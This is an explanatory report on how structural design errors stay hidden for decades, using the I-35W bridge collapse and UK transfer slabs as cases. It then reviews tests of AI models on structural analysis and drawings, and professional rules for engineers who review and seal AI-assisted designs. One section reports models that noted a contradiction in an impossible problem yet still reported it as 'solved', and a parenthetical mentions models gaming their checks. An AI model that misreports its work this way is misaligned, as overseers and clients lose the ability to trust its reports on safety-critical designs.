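# Overseeing AI in structural and civil design when errors surface years after construction

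## How a design error stays hidden for decades

Structural engineers decide how a building or bridge will carry its loads. They estimate those loads, choose the size and material of every part, and record this in calculations and drawings for a contractor to build from. AI systems now do some of that work. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can write calculations, code and reports and operate engineering software. Overseeing this work is hard, with or without AI, because a mistake in a structural design may do no visible harm for decades, and until it does, nobody may learn that the design was wrong.

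A latent defect is a fault that is present when a structure is finished but that ordinary inspection does not reveal. It can come from bad workmanship or from a design error, meaning a mistake in the calculations, assumptions or drawings that the contractor then faithfully builds into the structure.

### The I-35W bridge

The I-35W bridge, which carried eight lanes of traffic over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, opened in 1967. Its main section collapsed on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to a design error made more than forty years earlier (*Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge*, 2008).

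The error was in the gusset plates, the flat steel plates that tied the ends of the bridge's members together. Two long steel trusses, frames of straight members joined in triangles, held up the main part of the bridge, and gusset plates were riveted to both sides of each of their 112 joints. In January 2008 investigators announced that 16 of these plates, at 8 of the joints, were roughly half as thick as they needed to be (MPR News, *NTSB*, 2008). They were half an inch thick and should have been an inch (MPR News, *NTSB investigators surprised by what they found*, 2008). After the Board had finished its work, the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking put the count at 24 plates.

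The design firm, Sverdrup & Parcel of St. Louis, had the first chance to catch the error. A registered professional engineer there certified the final plans in March 1965. The NTSB concluded that the firm's quality control failed to make sure that somebody had done the right calculations for the main truss gusset plates. It is unclear how the wrong thickness got into the design, partly because investigators had not found the original gusset-plate calculations, as the engineering magazine ENR reported during the inquiry. *I-35W Bridge Collapse*, a note in the *Journal of Bridge Engineering*, points out that the thickness of the plates follows the bending calculated in a one-dimensional analysis, which treats the bridge roughly as a single long beam. If the designers sized the plates that way, they may not have properly accounted for the forces that diagonal members bring into a joint.

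Minnesota's transportation department approved the plans fifteen weeks after the engineer certified them. The NTSB found that inadequate review by federal and state officials contributed to the error.

Once the bridge was in service, the question changed from whether the design was right to whether the bridge could still carry its traffic. Engineers answer that with a load rating. For each part, they compute

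RF = (C − A₁D) / (A₂L)

where C is what the part can carry, D is the effect of the bridge's own weight, L is the effect of a standard truck, and A₁ and A₂ are safety factors. A result above 1 means the part can take the truck, and the lowest result among the parts sets the rating for the whole bridge. Because the formula subtracts the bridge's own weight first, a part with half its proper capacity loses much more than half its rating. With made-up numbers, if C is 100 and the factored weight and truck effects are 40 each, the rating factor is 1.5. Halve C and it drops to 0.25.

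So a load rating that included the gusset plates would have had a good chance of exposing them, but no rating included them. The national manual covered members but gave no method for rating the plates that connect them. Neither Minnesota's rating software nor the program about to replace it had any provision for gusset plates. Between 1983 and 2007, the bridge's recorded rating never fell below 53.6 tons, a rating factor of about 1.5 for the standard 36-ton truck. It rose to 59.4 tons even though the bridge gained weight in 1998. State officials attributed most of the rise to a newer calculation method that typically gives higher ratings. When an engineer reworked the figures in 1997 to allow for heavier barriers, the ratings for two sections fell, but no one entered the new values in the official record.

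Inspectors examined the bridge every year from 1971, and from 1994 they also made an annual close-up inspection of the members whose failure could bring the whole structure down. The superstructure was rated "poor" from 1991 on, at first because of its bearings, and inspectors recorded rust, lost metal and, on the approach spans, fatigue cracks. But the state's inspection list of about 150 elements did not include gusset plates as a separate element. In 1993 inspectors did note corrosion up to 3/16 of an inch deep on one gusset plate, and they recorded its original thickness as half an inch. They were comparing the plate with what the contractor had built, so they could not learn from the comparison what the designer should have specified. Mark Rosenker, the NTSB's chairman, told reporters that inspections would not have identified the error. The one visible sign was that some of the plates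 had bowed, and the NTSB criticised a general habit of paying too little attention to such distortion.

The most sophisticated study of the bridge was a 2001 University of Minnesota report on whether repeated loading was likely to crack its steel. The engineers fixed strain gauges to the trusses, drove trucks of known weight across the bridge, and built two- and three-dimensional computer models. They put no gauges on the gusset plates and left the plates out of the models. They concluded that fatigue cracking of the main trusses was unlikely, which was correct as far as anyone knows, and that the state could defer replacing the bridge.

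Much of this stemmed from the belief that gusset plates are stronger than the members they connect. Every state transportation official the NTSB contacted held this belief, and people in the industry described the usual way of designing the plates as very conservative. The belief is reasonable when the plates have been designed properly, but on I-35W it was a reason not to check whether they had been.

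### Why a flawed structure usually stands

The bridge carried traffic for forty years with plates half as thick as they should have been, mostly because of ordinary safety margins rather than luck.

The capacity of a part is the load it can carry, and the demand is the load it has to carry. The part fails when demand exceeds capacity. Engineers know neither figure exactly, because steel and concrete vary from batch to batch and nobody can predict the heaviest load of the next fifty years. Design codes, the published rules that a structural design must satisfy, therefore require a safety margin, which is extra capacity above the expected demand. The designer multiplies the expected loads by one set of factors, divides the expected strengths by another, and makes sure that capacity still covers demand.

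How big the margin should be is a question about probability. If R is capacity and S is the greatest demand over some period, the probability of failure is the probability that R is less than S. Engineers usually express it through a reliability index, β. In the simplest case, where R and S are independent and both follow a bell curve,

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²)

with σ standing for the spread of each. The index counts how many standard deviations separate the average outcome from failure, and a higher β means a safer part.

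Engineers generally design British structures to a target reliability index (β) of 3.8 over 50 years, according to *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs* (2026), a presentation by the Institution of Structural Engineers. That equals about 7 failures in 100,000 over 50 years, or 1.4 in a million per year. EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for structural design in Europe, has the same 50-year target for ordinary buildings and a one-year target of 4.7, which equals about 1.3 failures in a million. Both figures exclude human error. They assume that the design is correct and account only for normal variation in loads and materials.

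An invented example shows how a serious error can stay hidden. Suppose the heaviest load on a column in 50 years averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 15, and columns of this design can carry an average of 193 units, with a standard deviation of 19.3. This gives a β of 3.8, which is the target. If a calculation error reduces the capacity by a quarter, β falls to about 2.15 and the chance of failure over 50 years rises to 1.6 per cent. That is more than 200 times the target probability, and no code would allow it, yet about 98 of every 100 such columns would still be standing after 50 years.

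Real safety margins behave in much the same way. IStructE considers a part overstressed enough to use up all of the code's safety factors multiplied together, and puts its reliability index between 2.1 and 2.3. If that index covers 50 years, the chance of failure over that period is between 1 and 2 per cent. IStructE treats any lower index as unacceptable, yet the building's owner would notice nothing.

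How long an error stays hidden also depends on its size. A structure carries its own weight from the first day and ordinary traffic or furniture soon afterwards, so a very large error tends to show up during construction or early in use. The safety margin covers a small error permanently. An error in between can stay hidden for decades because it matters only under a rare load.

On I-35W both the ordinary and the rare loads grew. In 1977 the state thickened the concrete deck, which added more than 3 million pounds, and new barriers and railings in 1998 added another 1.13 million. Daily traffic rose from 60,600 vehicles in 1976 to 141,000 in 2004. On the afternoon of 1 August 2007, a contractor's crew resurfacing the deck put eight piles of sand and gravel in two closed lanes, centred over the joints known as U10, where the NTSB believes the collapse began. The piles and the machinery around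 them weighed about 579,000 pounds. The state calculated that the piles weighed about four times as much per foot as the load that designers assume for a lane. When state engineers checked this loading after the collapse, they again left out the gusset plates, and every member they did check was within its limits.

Nine days earlier, the same contractor had stockpiled 144 tons of sand and gravel on a different stretch of the truss, and the bridge had carried it. Anyone assessing the design would have taken that as evidence that it was sound.

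### Transfer slabs

In the I-35W case, one firm made a mistake on one bridge. In Britain, the concern is a gap in the usual method of designing a common type of floor, which can lead many engineers to make errors in many buildings.

The columns in a block of flats do not always line up from top to bottom, because a developer may want small rooms upstairs and wide shop floors or parking bays below. Where the two layouts meet, engineers often use a transfer slab, a thick flat plate of reinforced concrete that carries the load sideways from the columns above to the columns below. IStructE gives several reasons why these became popular from about 2000. Flat formwork was cheaper and quicker than casting beams. Contractors were increasingly in charge of design as well as construction. Finite element software, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces in each, also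 let engineers design complicated layouts they would once have avoided.

The code rules had not kept up with the layouts. The main worry is punching shear, a brittle failure in which a column pushes through a slab, sometimes with little warning. Under Eurocode 2, the European code for concrete, the engineer checks for it by drawing a loop around the column, at a distance of twice the slab's effective depth, and comparing the shear stress along that loop with what the concrete can resist. This works when the load arrives fairly evenly from all sides. But when a column above a transfer slab lands only a short distance from a column below, much of the load travels directly between them and concentrates on one side of the loop. A check based on even loading can miss that peak.

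IStructE's guidance for new slabs bases the method of checking on the clear distance between the upper and lower columns. If that distance is more than four times the slab's depth, the loops do not overlap and the engineer can check each column separately. Between one and a half and four depths, the engineer has to draw tighter loops that just touch, and check the peak force near the point where they meet. Below one and a half depths, punching checks no longer apply, and the engineer needs a model that treats the concrete as an imaginary truss of struts and ties.

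The software was also a source of error, because a three-dimensional model of the whole building may underestimate the load that reaches the transfer slab. A slab could then pass its check against a load that was too low. The Concrete Centre's *Transfer slabs* adds that the true path of the load depends on the order in which the contractor builds and props the floors, which the designer is unlikely to know, and that designers took different approaches because they lacked guidance. The buildings therefore do not all contain the same mistake, and many may be fine, but nobody can declare them safe as a group.

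British engineers had been using transfer slabs for about 25 years when the institution published its guide in November 2024. A month later CROSS-UK, a safety reporting scheme for structural engineers, issued a commentary on punching shear in these slabs (Rushton, 2026). On 19 December 2025, England's Building Safety Regulator acknowledged in a letter to building owners, *Potential risks from transfer slabs in buildings* (2025), that the new guide raised questions about how engineers had designed existing slabs. The regulator added that it knew of no building in the UK that had collapsed for this reason.

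By July 2026 the position was somewhat worse. In *Transfer slabs in buildings*, its fuller advice to owners, the Building Safety Regulator said a small number of buildings had shown local distress and needed urgent work, though it still thought most transfer slabs were likely to be adequate and still knew of no collapse. It told owners to find out whether they had a transfer slab, to look for cracks and for doors sticking on the floors just above it, and to bring in a structural engineer before changing the loads or cutting holes. Nobody has a count of the buildings. IStructE says in a set of questions and answers, *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs, July 2026* (2026), that it collects no such data and does not expect to publish its guidance on assessing existing slabs until spring or summer 2027.

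Royal Gateway is a group of five residential blocks in Canning Town, east London. English law now requires a "safety case" for tall residential buildings, a document that explains how the managers are controlling fire and structural risks. When the managing company had one prepared, structural engineers reviewed the drawings and became concerned about the transfer slabs, according to *The transfer slab crisis deepens* (Apps, 2026). They visited on 21 October 2026 and found one slab visibly sagging and cracking. Two days later, more than 200 households had to leave the three blocks above it, and about 100 more left the other two on 2 November, according to Inside Housing's *Residents still living in blocks with ‘imminent risk to life’*. One evacuated tenant had rented there for seven years, according to Inside Housing's *Royal Gateway transfer slab emergency evacuation*.

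Apps calls the slab "apparently inadequate". The public evidence supports little more than that, and poor construction may turn out to have contributed. But the engineers first became suspicious from the drawings and only then inspected the concrete. On I-35W, people kept examining the steel, and nobody rechecked the gusset-plate calculations. IStructE similarly notes that the absence of visible defects does not prove that a slab is safe.

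### What a clean record is worth

In most skilled work, people improve by finding out when they were wrong, but structural engineers often don't find out. The engineer Andrew Lawrence has argued that someone in the profession can repeat the same mistake for years and still have an impressive record, because the structures stay standing and each one looks like a success.

A simple calculation supports Lawrence's point. Suppose an engineer designs five structures a year for 20 years and makes the same error in all of them, removing a quarter of the capacity as in the example above. The 100 structures have an average age of ten years, so together they have been in service for 1,000 years. A 1.6 per cent chance of failure over 50 years is about 3 in 10,000 a year, if we simplify by spreading the risk evenly. The engineer should therefore expect about 0.3 failures over the 20 years. Nearly three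 in four such engineers would have had no failure, despite running more than 200 times the intended risk. A careful engineer with 100 sound structures would also have had none, so clients could not tell the two apart by their records.

In a 2003 study of 503 bridge failures in the United States between 1989 and 2000, Wardhana and Hadipriono found that the bridges were 52.5 years old on average when they failed, with ages ranging from one year to 157. The average age at failure does not necessarily show how long design errors typically stay hidden.

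Floods and the scouring of riverbeds around foundations caused about half of those failures, and collisions and overloading caused many of the rest, so the average age at failure does not measure how long design errors stay hidden. The average also depends heavily on how old the country's bridges were in the 1990s. A bridge built in 1985 could not have entered the study at an age above 15, even if its faults would have taken decades to surface.

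Even a study limited to design errors would have trouble measuring how long they stay hidden, because a list of failures includes only the errors that have already caused one. It omits errors that engineers find and repair in time, and errors that no load has yet exposed. After the I-35W collapse, Minnesota's governor ordered the state to recalculate the capacity of 23 main highway bridges of similar design, and the NTSB later documented deficient gusset plates on other bridges in Minnesota and Ohio. Those bridges had not collapsed, so their errors had no age at failure to record.

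## What AI does in structural design and the errors it makes

People made the mistake in the I-35W plates. AI models now do some of the same kind of work, but it is hard to establish how much. Firms rarely publish which of their calculations a model produced, and much of the public information comes from companies that sell software or advice.

Bluebeam, which sells software to the construction industry, surveyed 750 Americans who work in architecture, engineering and construction. Building Design + Construction's *AI paradox* (2026) relays its findings that most firms had not taken AI beyond pilot programmes and that those that had made large savings. Bluebeam has an interest in reporting savings but not slow uptake, so the slow uptake is easier to believe. In March 2026 ASCE, the American Society of Civil Engineers, published interviews with people at three large engineering firms, Walter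 P Moore, WSP and Arup. They talked at length about how to organise a firm's data and keep confidential documents out of public AI tools, which suggests that many offices are still at an early stage.

### From the brief to the drawings

A design starts with a brief, such as an office block of a given size on a given site. The engineer first works out the loads from the building's own weight, people and furniture, wind, snow and sometimes earthquakes. Most of the figures come from design codes, and at this stage engineers mainly use LLMs to look things up. NCSEA, an American association of structural engineers, offers a chatbot that draws on its webinars and magazine articles. But *Transforming Structural Engineering* (Dane and Naser, 2025) described a tool that could reliably state the code's load for a storage mezzanine as still in the future, partly because models had trouble reading the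 codes' many tables.

*Calculation models*, from Britain's Institution of Structural Engineers, advises engineers to ask an LLM for the formula for one check at a time, with the clause number, and then look up both in the code, because LLMs sometimes invent them. It also advises engineers to do the arithmetic themselves. The institution took its list of typical LLM errors from ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and checked the answer in June 2025. Later tests show that some of the list is out of date.

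Next the engineer decides where the columns, beams and walls go. AI optimisation tools can generate and compare thousands of arrangements, but Dane and Naser said that only a few firms had them and used them only in early design. In *Can AI Co-Design Structures?*, Block (2026) demonstrated an agent (an LLM that works in steps and operates software) that turns a written request into an editable structural model. Block calls the results preliminary.

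The engineer then builds a computer model of the structure, applies the loads and calculates the forces in each part. Neither ASCE nor Dane and Naser describes a firm that lets an LLM build this model for a live project. Researchers have tested LLMs heavily on this task, though, and most of the evidence on errors comes from their tests.

Once the forces are known, the engineer chooses the size of each member. The engineering firm Thornton Tomasetti has an AI tool called Asterisk that takes in a building's geometry and its wind and earthquake criteria and returns member sizes, quantities of material and embodied carbon. This is the firm's own account, since Dane works there, and it includes no figures for how accurate the sizes are or how many finished buildings relied on them. Researchers are also building systems around an external program that verifies the design. *Verification-driven closed-loop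 multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) describes one.

Connections are designed after the members, and there is much less evidence on how well AI designs them. The frame tests described below go only as far as the forces in the members, so a model could get full marks without working out the thickness of a gusset plate.

The drawings come last. Engineers can already upload a schedule of reinforcing bars with a contractor's detailed drawings and have an AI tool cross-check the two in seconds. Dane and Naser consider this useful preparation but "nowhere near a complete review". The best evidence on producing drawings comes from *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on sheets from real bridge and tunnel projects. The best model scored above 90 per cent both at answering questions about the drawings and at redrawing a single page.

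It did much worse when the design changed. In one task the researchers widened a slab from 325 to 350 centimetres and asked for the new sheet. The number and length of the reinforcing bars and the rows in the schedule all depend on such dimensions. Across 19 such tasks, the best model scored 48 per cent, measured by the share of required changes it got right. A sheet that shows the new width but the old bars looks finished, and a contractor could build from it.

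Zheng and colleagues also checked how the models organised their files. Drawing software sorts lines into layers, for example one for reinforcement and one for the outline of the concrete, so that an engineer can select or change all lines of one kind at once. The best model scored 60 per cent on this check. Layering mistakes don't show in a printed drawing, but they could mislead whoever edits the file next.

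### Tests on structural analysis

*Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 20 plane frames, which are flat skeletons of beams and columns. The frames had irregular numbers of storeys and bays. The models had to turn a written description of each frame's geometry, supports, loads and materials into a complete input file for OpenSees, an open-source analysis program, or for one of two commercial programs, SAP2000 and ETABS. Each model made ten attempts per frame in each program, or 600 in all. An attempt counted as correct only if the resulting internal forces agreed with a reference solution.

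GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both failed every problem in SAP2000 and ETABS, mostly because of file format errors. SAP2000 recognises a table only by its exact name, and GPT-5.2 often wrote "LOAD PATTERNS" instead of "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". Gemini 3 Pro got the table names right but made up names for the coordinates inside them. ETABS organises a building by storeys, but both models listed every point and member separately, as one would for OpenSees.

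About 51 per cent of GPT-5.2's OpenSees files ran, but only 18 per cent gave the right forces, so nearly two-thirds of its working files analysed the wrong structure. In one, a beam ran from the leftmost column to the rightmost, across a middle bay that should have stopped at a lower storey. Another connected the supports to each other. Gemini 3 Pro got 79 per cent right, and all its files that ran were correct.

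The researchers' system averaged 98 per cent on OpenSees, 100 on SAP2000 and 99 on ETABS. It splits the job among several agents, which work out the geometry and loads and then translate them for each program. It runs on smaller, cheaper models than the two it beat, so the zeros probably reflect unfamiliar file formats more than an inability to understand frames. The comparison also favoured the researchers' system. The frames came from the group's earlier work, and its agents were given each program's syntax rules, while the general models got only the problem and the type of file to produce.

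A follow-up in June, *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), moved to ten three-dimensional frames in SAP2000. The newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro again scored zero, while the group's own system averaged 90 per cent. That system sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, left out loads, or added loads that were not in the description. These errors deserve more attention than the zeros because a file containing one can still run normally.

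*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often that happens. Nine AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each attempted 50 fully specified tasks three times. They worked in two setups, one with generic tools and one with a workflow that supplies guidance for the type of structure and validates the structural model before analysing it.

| Share of 1,350 attempts | Generic tools | Specialised workflow |
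|---|---|---|
| Produced a structural model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Ran an analysis | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Matched the reference structure | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Matched the reference results | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Met every requirement | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With generic tools, at least three in five of the attempts that ran analysed a structure that didn't match the reference. The specialised workflow cut that to about one in eleven. Some of the mismatches may be acceptable engineering, because the comparison fails any structural model with a missing or extra member, and two competent engineers can simplify the same building differently. The workflow was also inconsistent. Each AI model attempted each task three times, and in 27 per cent of these sets some attempts passed and others failed. When the AI models worked from an image or a drawing file instead of text, they identified the type of structure 80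 per cent of the time but rebuilt it correctly only 54 per cent.

### How newer models do

Stronger models have since appeared. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (October 2026) reported that four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, solved all 52 of their standard mechanics problems. The institution's warning about arithmetic looks out of date for problems of this size.

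Yang and Wang also wrote 30 harder problems in two versions, one sound and one physically impossible, and did not warn the models. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 out of 90. In 11 of those 12 cases, the reply pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but still reported the original as "solved".

One of these problems involved a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but cannot pull it down. Under the stated loads the left end must lift by about 3.5 millimetres, but the problem gave a gauge reading that put it 2.8 millimetres lower. Claude Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the reading aside and marked the problem solved. A sensible engineer may well do the same if the gauge was faulty, but someone has to check whether it was. Software that reads only the word "solved" would not prompt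 that check.

Full engineering jobs remain much harder. In *PLE*, Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave models 85 jobs, each with dozens of project files to search through. Ten were structural, such as sizing a steel roof deck and its joists for drifting snow. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 50.6 per cent overall and 46.6 per cent on the structural jobs.

Most of the design jobs behind those scores also reward economy, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a structure would fall down. A design that meets every requirement at an unimpressive cost earns only 40 per cent. The team also made many of the jobs harder until an earlier model stopped doing well on them. The results are more useful for the 41 jobs that engineers and AI agents wrote together, which include all the structural ones. Opus 5.5's work on those jobs met 91 per cent of the requirements on average. But a structure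 has to meet every requirement for safety and feasibility, and only 41 per cent of the items it delivered did.

Claude Fable 5.2, which is newer still, came first in physical engineering in *OWE-Bench* (2026), ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 57.3 per cent. That benchmark covers engineering in general, so it is weak evidence about structural design. None of these later tests repeats the April frame problems.

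### How soon each error shows

For oversight, the number of errors matters less than how long each one stays hidden. (Models that game their checks are a separate problem from the plain mistakes discussed here.)

When a file will not run, the engineer sees the error within seconds. All the failed imports into SAP2000 and ETABS were of this type, and they wasted an engineer's time but put nobody at risk.

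A result that breaks equilibrium takes a little longer to find. The supports of a structure at rest must together push up with a force equal to the total downward load. If the loads add up to 240 kilonewtons and the supports carry 200, then 40 are unaccounted for. (A kilonewton, kN, is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms.) Anyone can check this in minutes, and the check would expose some of the loads that the system of Geng and colleagues left out. But the total has to come from the brief, because analysis software balances whatever loads it receives, and the supports will match the loads in the model even if one is missing.

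A wrong support, a wrong section or a load in the wrong place can pass both of those checks. Researchers catch such errors by comparing against a reference model, but a design office has none for a new building. Somebody must notice that the model differs from the intended building, or the error may stay hidden until a rare load occurs.

Some errors never enter the structural model. An analysis can be correct in every figure while the drawings show a connection that is too weak, or too little concrete over the reinforcing bars to keep out the water and salt that rust them. Rust can take decades to do serious damage. The gusset plates on the I-35W bridge are an example of a weak connection, and later computer models of the bridge also left them out.

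Better models may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Walter P Moore tried an AI model on the exam that American engineers take for their licence, and it got about 70 per cent right. Dan Reynolds, who leads the firm's AI work, told ASCE that he would be no more comfortable letting a model run a whole design if it were right 98 per cent of the time, because the other 2 per cent would be that much harder to find. This is one practitioner's judgement, and he offered no measurements to support it.

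### A clean calculation for the wrong beam

A small invented example shows how an error can survive a tidy calculation. A steel beam spans 8 metres under an office floor. It carries a permanent load of 10 kN per metre and must be able to carry up to 11 kN per metre of people and furniture. With the usual Eurocode factors of 1.35 and 1.5, the design load is

w = 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 11 = 30 kN per metre

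The beam has to resist the bending moment, which measures how strongly the load bends it at each point. The moment depends on the supports. A fixed end cannot rotate, and a pinned end rotates freely and carries no moment. For a span L, the largest moments are:

- Both ends fixed: wL²/12 = 160 kNm at the ends and wL²/24 = 80 kNm in the middle.
- Both ends pinned: wL²/8 = 240 kNm in the middle.

Suppose an AI model writes the analysis file for a beam with fixed ends, while the drawings show simple bolted connections that behave as pins. The program calculates a maximum moment of 160 kNm, and the designer picks a beam that can carry exactly that. The file runs, and the equilibrium check passes because each support carries 120 kN of the 240 kN total load, as it would with pinned ends. The arithmetic is correct, but the real beam has to resist 240 kNm, 50% more than it can carry.

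The beam would probably stand for years anyway. On an ordinary day the floor might hold 4 kN per metre of people and furniture, which together with the permanent load produces a moment of 112 kNm. The moment passes 160 kNm only when the floor is almost full. At the full 11 kN per metre it reaches 168 kNm, and the beam might survive even that, because steel is usually somewhat stronger than its nominal strength. The one visible clue is that a pinned beam sags five times as much as the same beam with fixed ends, so someone may notice the floor. The same mistake is worse in reinforced concrete, where the designer would size the bottom bars at mid-span for 80 kNm when the actual moment would be 240 kNm.

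### Failures in service

ASCE, Dane and Naser, and the reports on the tests above don't mention any structure in service that failed because of an AI model's design error. So far this is weak evidence of safety, because most firms are still running pilots, large buildings take years to design and build, and LLMs capable of useful engineering work are only a few years old. Any structures they helped design are few and new. Even if 1,000 such structures had each been in use for a year, and a design error had cut the capacity of every one by a quarter, there would probably have been no failure yet, as with the engineer who repeated one error for 20 years.

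Even when a structure fails, investigators may be unable to connect the failure to an AI model. Investigators of the I-35W bridge collapse had trouble finding the original gusset-plate calculations. If a firm keeps its calculations but doesn't record which ones an AI model produced, investigators would face a similar gap.

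## The view that a responsible engineer should review and sign

By the time an AI model's design error brings down a building, the firm that used the model may have replaced it many times. The engineering profession's main answer is that a named person should be responsible for the design from the start. On this view, AI is a tool, and a competent engineer decides when to use it, reviews what it produces and answers for the result.

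ASCE's *Policy Statement 573* (2024) gives the usual reasons, which are that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) likewise leaves the final decision with engineers and holds AI-assisted work to the same safety standards as other work. The National Society of Professional Engineers, an American body, would go further by extending licensing standards to the people who build or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety.

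However, an engineer can be fully accountable for a design and still be unable to find an error in it.

### What the seal means

In the United States, a licensed engineer seals and signs the final drawings. Under Alabama's *Administrative Code Chapter 330-X-2 Definitions*, the rules of the state's engineering licensing board, an engineer who seals and signs work accepts responsibility for it and confirms having been in "responsible charge" of it. That means direct control, personal supervision and legal responsibility. The engineer must have made the technical decisions and used professional judgment on every engineering matter in the design.

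The seal does not promise that the design is correct. Alabama's rules state that an engineer's sealed certification is no guarantee or warranty. They set the standard of care at the skill that other engineers ordinarily use in similar circumstances, at the same time and in the same place. This gives the public little protection from a mistake that the whole profession makes. Before the I-35W collapse, for instance, an engineer who trusted gusset plates without checking them was doing what colleagues did. (How long an engineer stays liable is a separate question.)

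Responsible charge also has to last for the whole job. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* excludes engineers who review drawings only after someone else has prepared them. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects' *Direct Supervision of Work* similarly requires continuous examination and direction as the work develops. So an engineer who only reads and seals a finished design from an AI model has probably not met the definition, however carefully they read it.

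North Carolina's licensing board applies the idea to AI in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). The engineer must control the input data, keep records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. Being able to reproduce a calculation is a much weaker requirement than reproducing it. Most engineers could work out the bending moment in the office beam described earlier, but the error would go undetected unless someone actually did the calculation with the right supports.

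In 2025, NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, adopted a position calling for independent checks before an engineer uses AI output, but the council cannot bind the states. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to engineers for their "awareness and consideration" in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho had not made it law. The board also reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses.

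NSPE's ethics board applied this principle in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An engineer whose mentor had just retired used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the plans, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board did not object to using AI for the plans, but ruled that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge. It compared AI to an intern, whose recommendations an engineer should challenge and understand before accepting. The client could see the errors in this case on the drawings, but a client would be much less likely to notice a connection that was too weak.

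Britain relies more on registration than on a seal. The Engineering Council, which regulates the profession, keeps a register of chartered engineers who have shown their competence to a professional institution. People outside the register can still end up designing structures. Building Engineer's *CROSS UK REPORT* describes an architectural designer who prepared the structural calculations for a home extension, apparently without enough experience.

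The Institution of Structural Engineers advises its members that a competent chartered or licensed engineer should check work an LLM has helped to produce, treating it like a graduate's work, and accept responsibility for its correctness. Britain's surveyors, by contrast, have had mandatory requirements since March 2026, under RICS's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (2025).

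### What firms should do

IStructE's *Implementing AI in structural engineering* turns the principle into office procedures. Its main safeguard against AI design errors is to have a senior engineer review any design that AI produces. If the senior engineer first sees the design when it is finished, the review would fall short of responsible charge as NSPE defines it.

IStructE also wants firms to have a way for staff to report concerns about AI, anonymously if necessary. Firms should be able to shut down an unsafe tool and track the projects where its errors may have gone unnoticed. Tracking matters a lot for latent defects. If a firm discovers in 2040 that a tool it used in 2027 had been giving beams the wrong supports, it needs to know which buildings to re-examine. So it has to keep its records after the tool is gone, and probably after everyone who used it has left the firm.

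IStructE warns that firms may deskill their younger engineers by giving AI the work that graduates used to do. It suggests withholding these tools from the most junior staff until they have shown that they understand the process. It also points out that smaller design teams put more of the burden on each person who remains.

The law in many jurisdictions requires "competent persons" to carry out design. IStructE asks firms whether they still meet that requirement when AI does the designing, but it leaves the question open.

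### What a defensible file contains

If a dispute arises years later, the engineer may have to show that the review was real. In the STRUCTURE magazine article *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines two firms that both use machine learning and design identical steel connections for the same building, but keep very different files.

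The first firm's file contains:

- hand calculations that agree with the model's predictions, or upper and lower limits from simpler methods where a full hand calculation is impractical
- the grades of steel, types of connection and types of frame for which the model is valid
- a reason for each time the engineer overrode the model, and extra safety factors where its training data was thin
- enough detail for another engineer to repeat the whole design without the model.

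The second firm's file contains screenshots from a vendor's website, a few spot checks on random connections and the vendor's claim of 95 per cent reliability. Naser expects a court to judge the first firm by the ordinary standard of professional negligence. The second could be accused of "plan stamping", or sealing work it did not control. A claimant might also argue that the design was a defective product, in which case the engineer's care would be no defence. These are predictions about invented cases, and Naser cites no court decision that settles the point.

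The two designs are identical, so the files affect who pays but not whether the building stands. In a real office, the first firm would also be more likely to find a mistake. Investigators of the I-35W bridge first counted 8 joints out of 112 with plates that were too thin. Someone who checked five joints at random would have had about a 69 per cent chance of missing all eight.

Naser's second experiment is about disclosure. Eighteen months after a building opens, its owner converts part of it to dense storage, and some partitions crack. If the engineer never mentioned machine learning, the owner can say that knowing about it would have changed their decisions about monitoring or load limits. Naser therefore considers the method and its limits material information. NSPE's ethics board saw no duty to tell the client about AI unless the contract requires it, although it favoured openness when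 AI plays a large part. Naser has the better argument for slow failures, because the people who alter a building in 30 years will probably have only the file to consult.

The third experiment takes place after construction. An engineer raises the alarm threshold on a building's sensors. In one version, the engineer explains the change only by email, and the staff forget that crowded events need separate advice, so they do nothing when a conference overloads a corner of the floor.

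### The Citicorp tower

The best case for a responsible engineer comes from Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan completed in 1977. A church occupied a corner of the site, so the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, moved the tower's main columns from the corners to the middle of each side. The columns raised the building nine storeys and let it project 72 feet over a new church, according to Penn State's *Citicorp Center*.

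*The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995) describes how an engineering student writing a paper on the tower phoned LeMessurier's office in June 1978. LeMessurier went back to the design and concluded that it was deficient. He was concerned about wind striking a corner of the tower, which pushes on two faces at once, and about the strength of the bolted joints in the diagonal braces.

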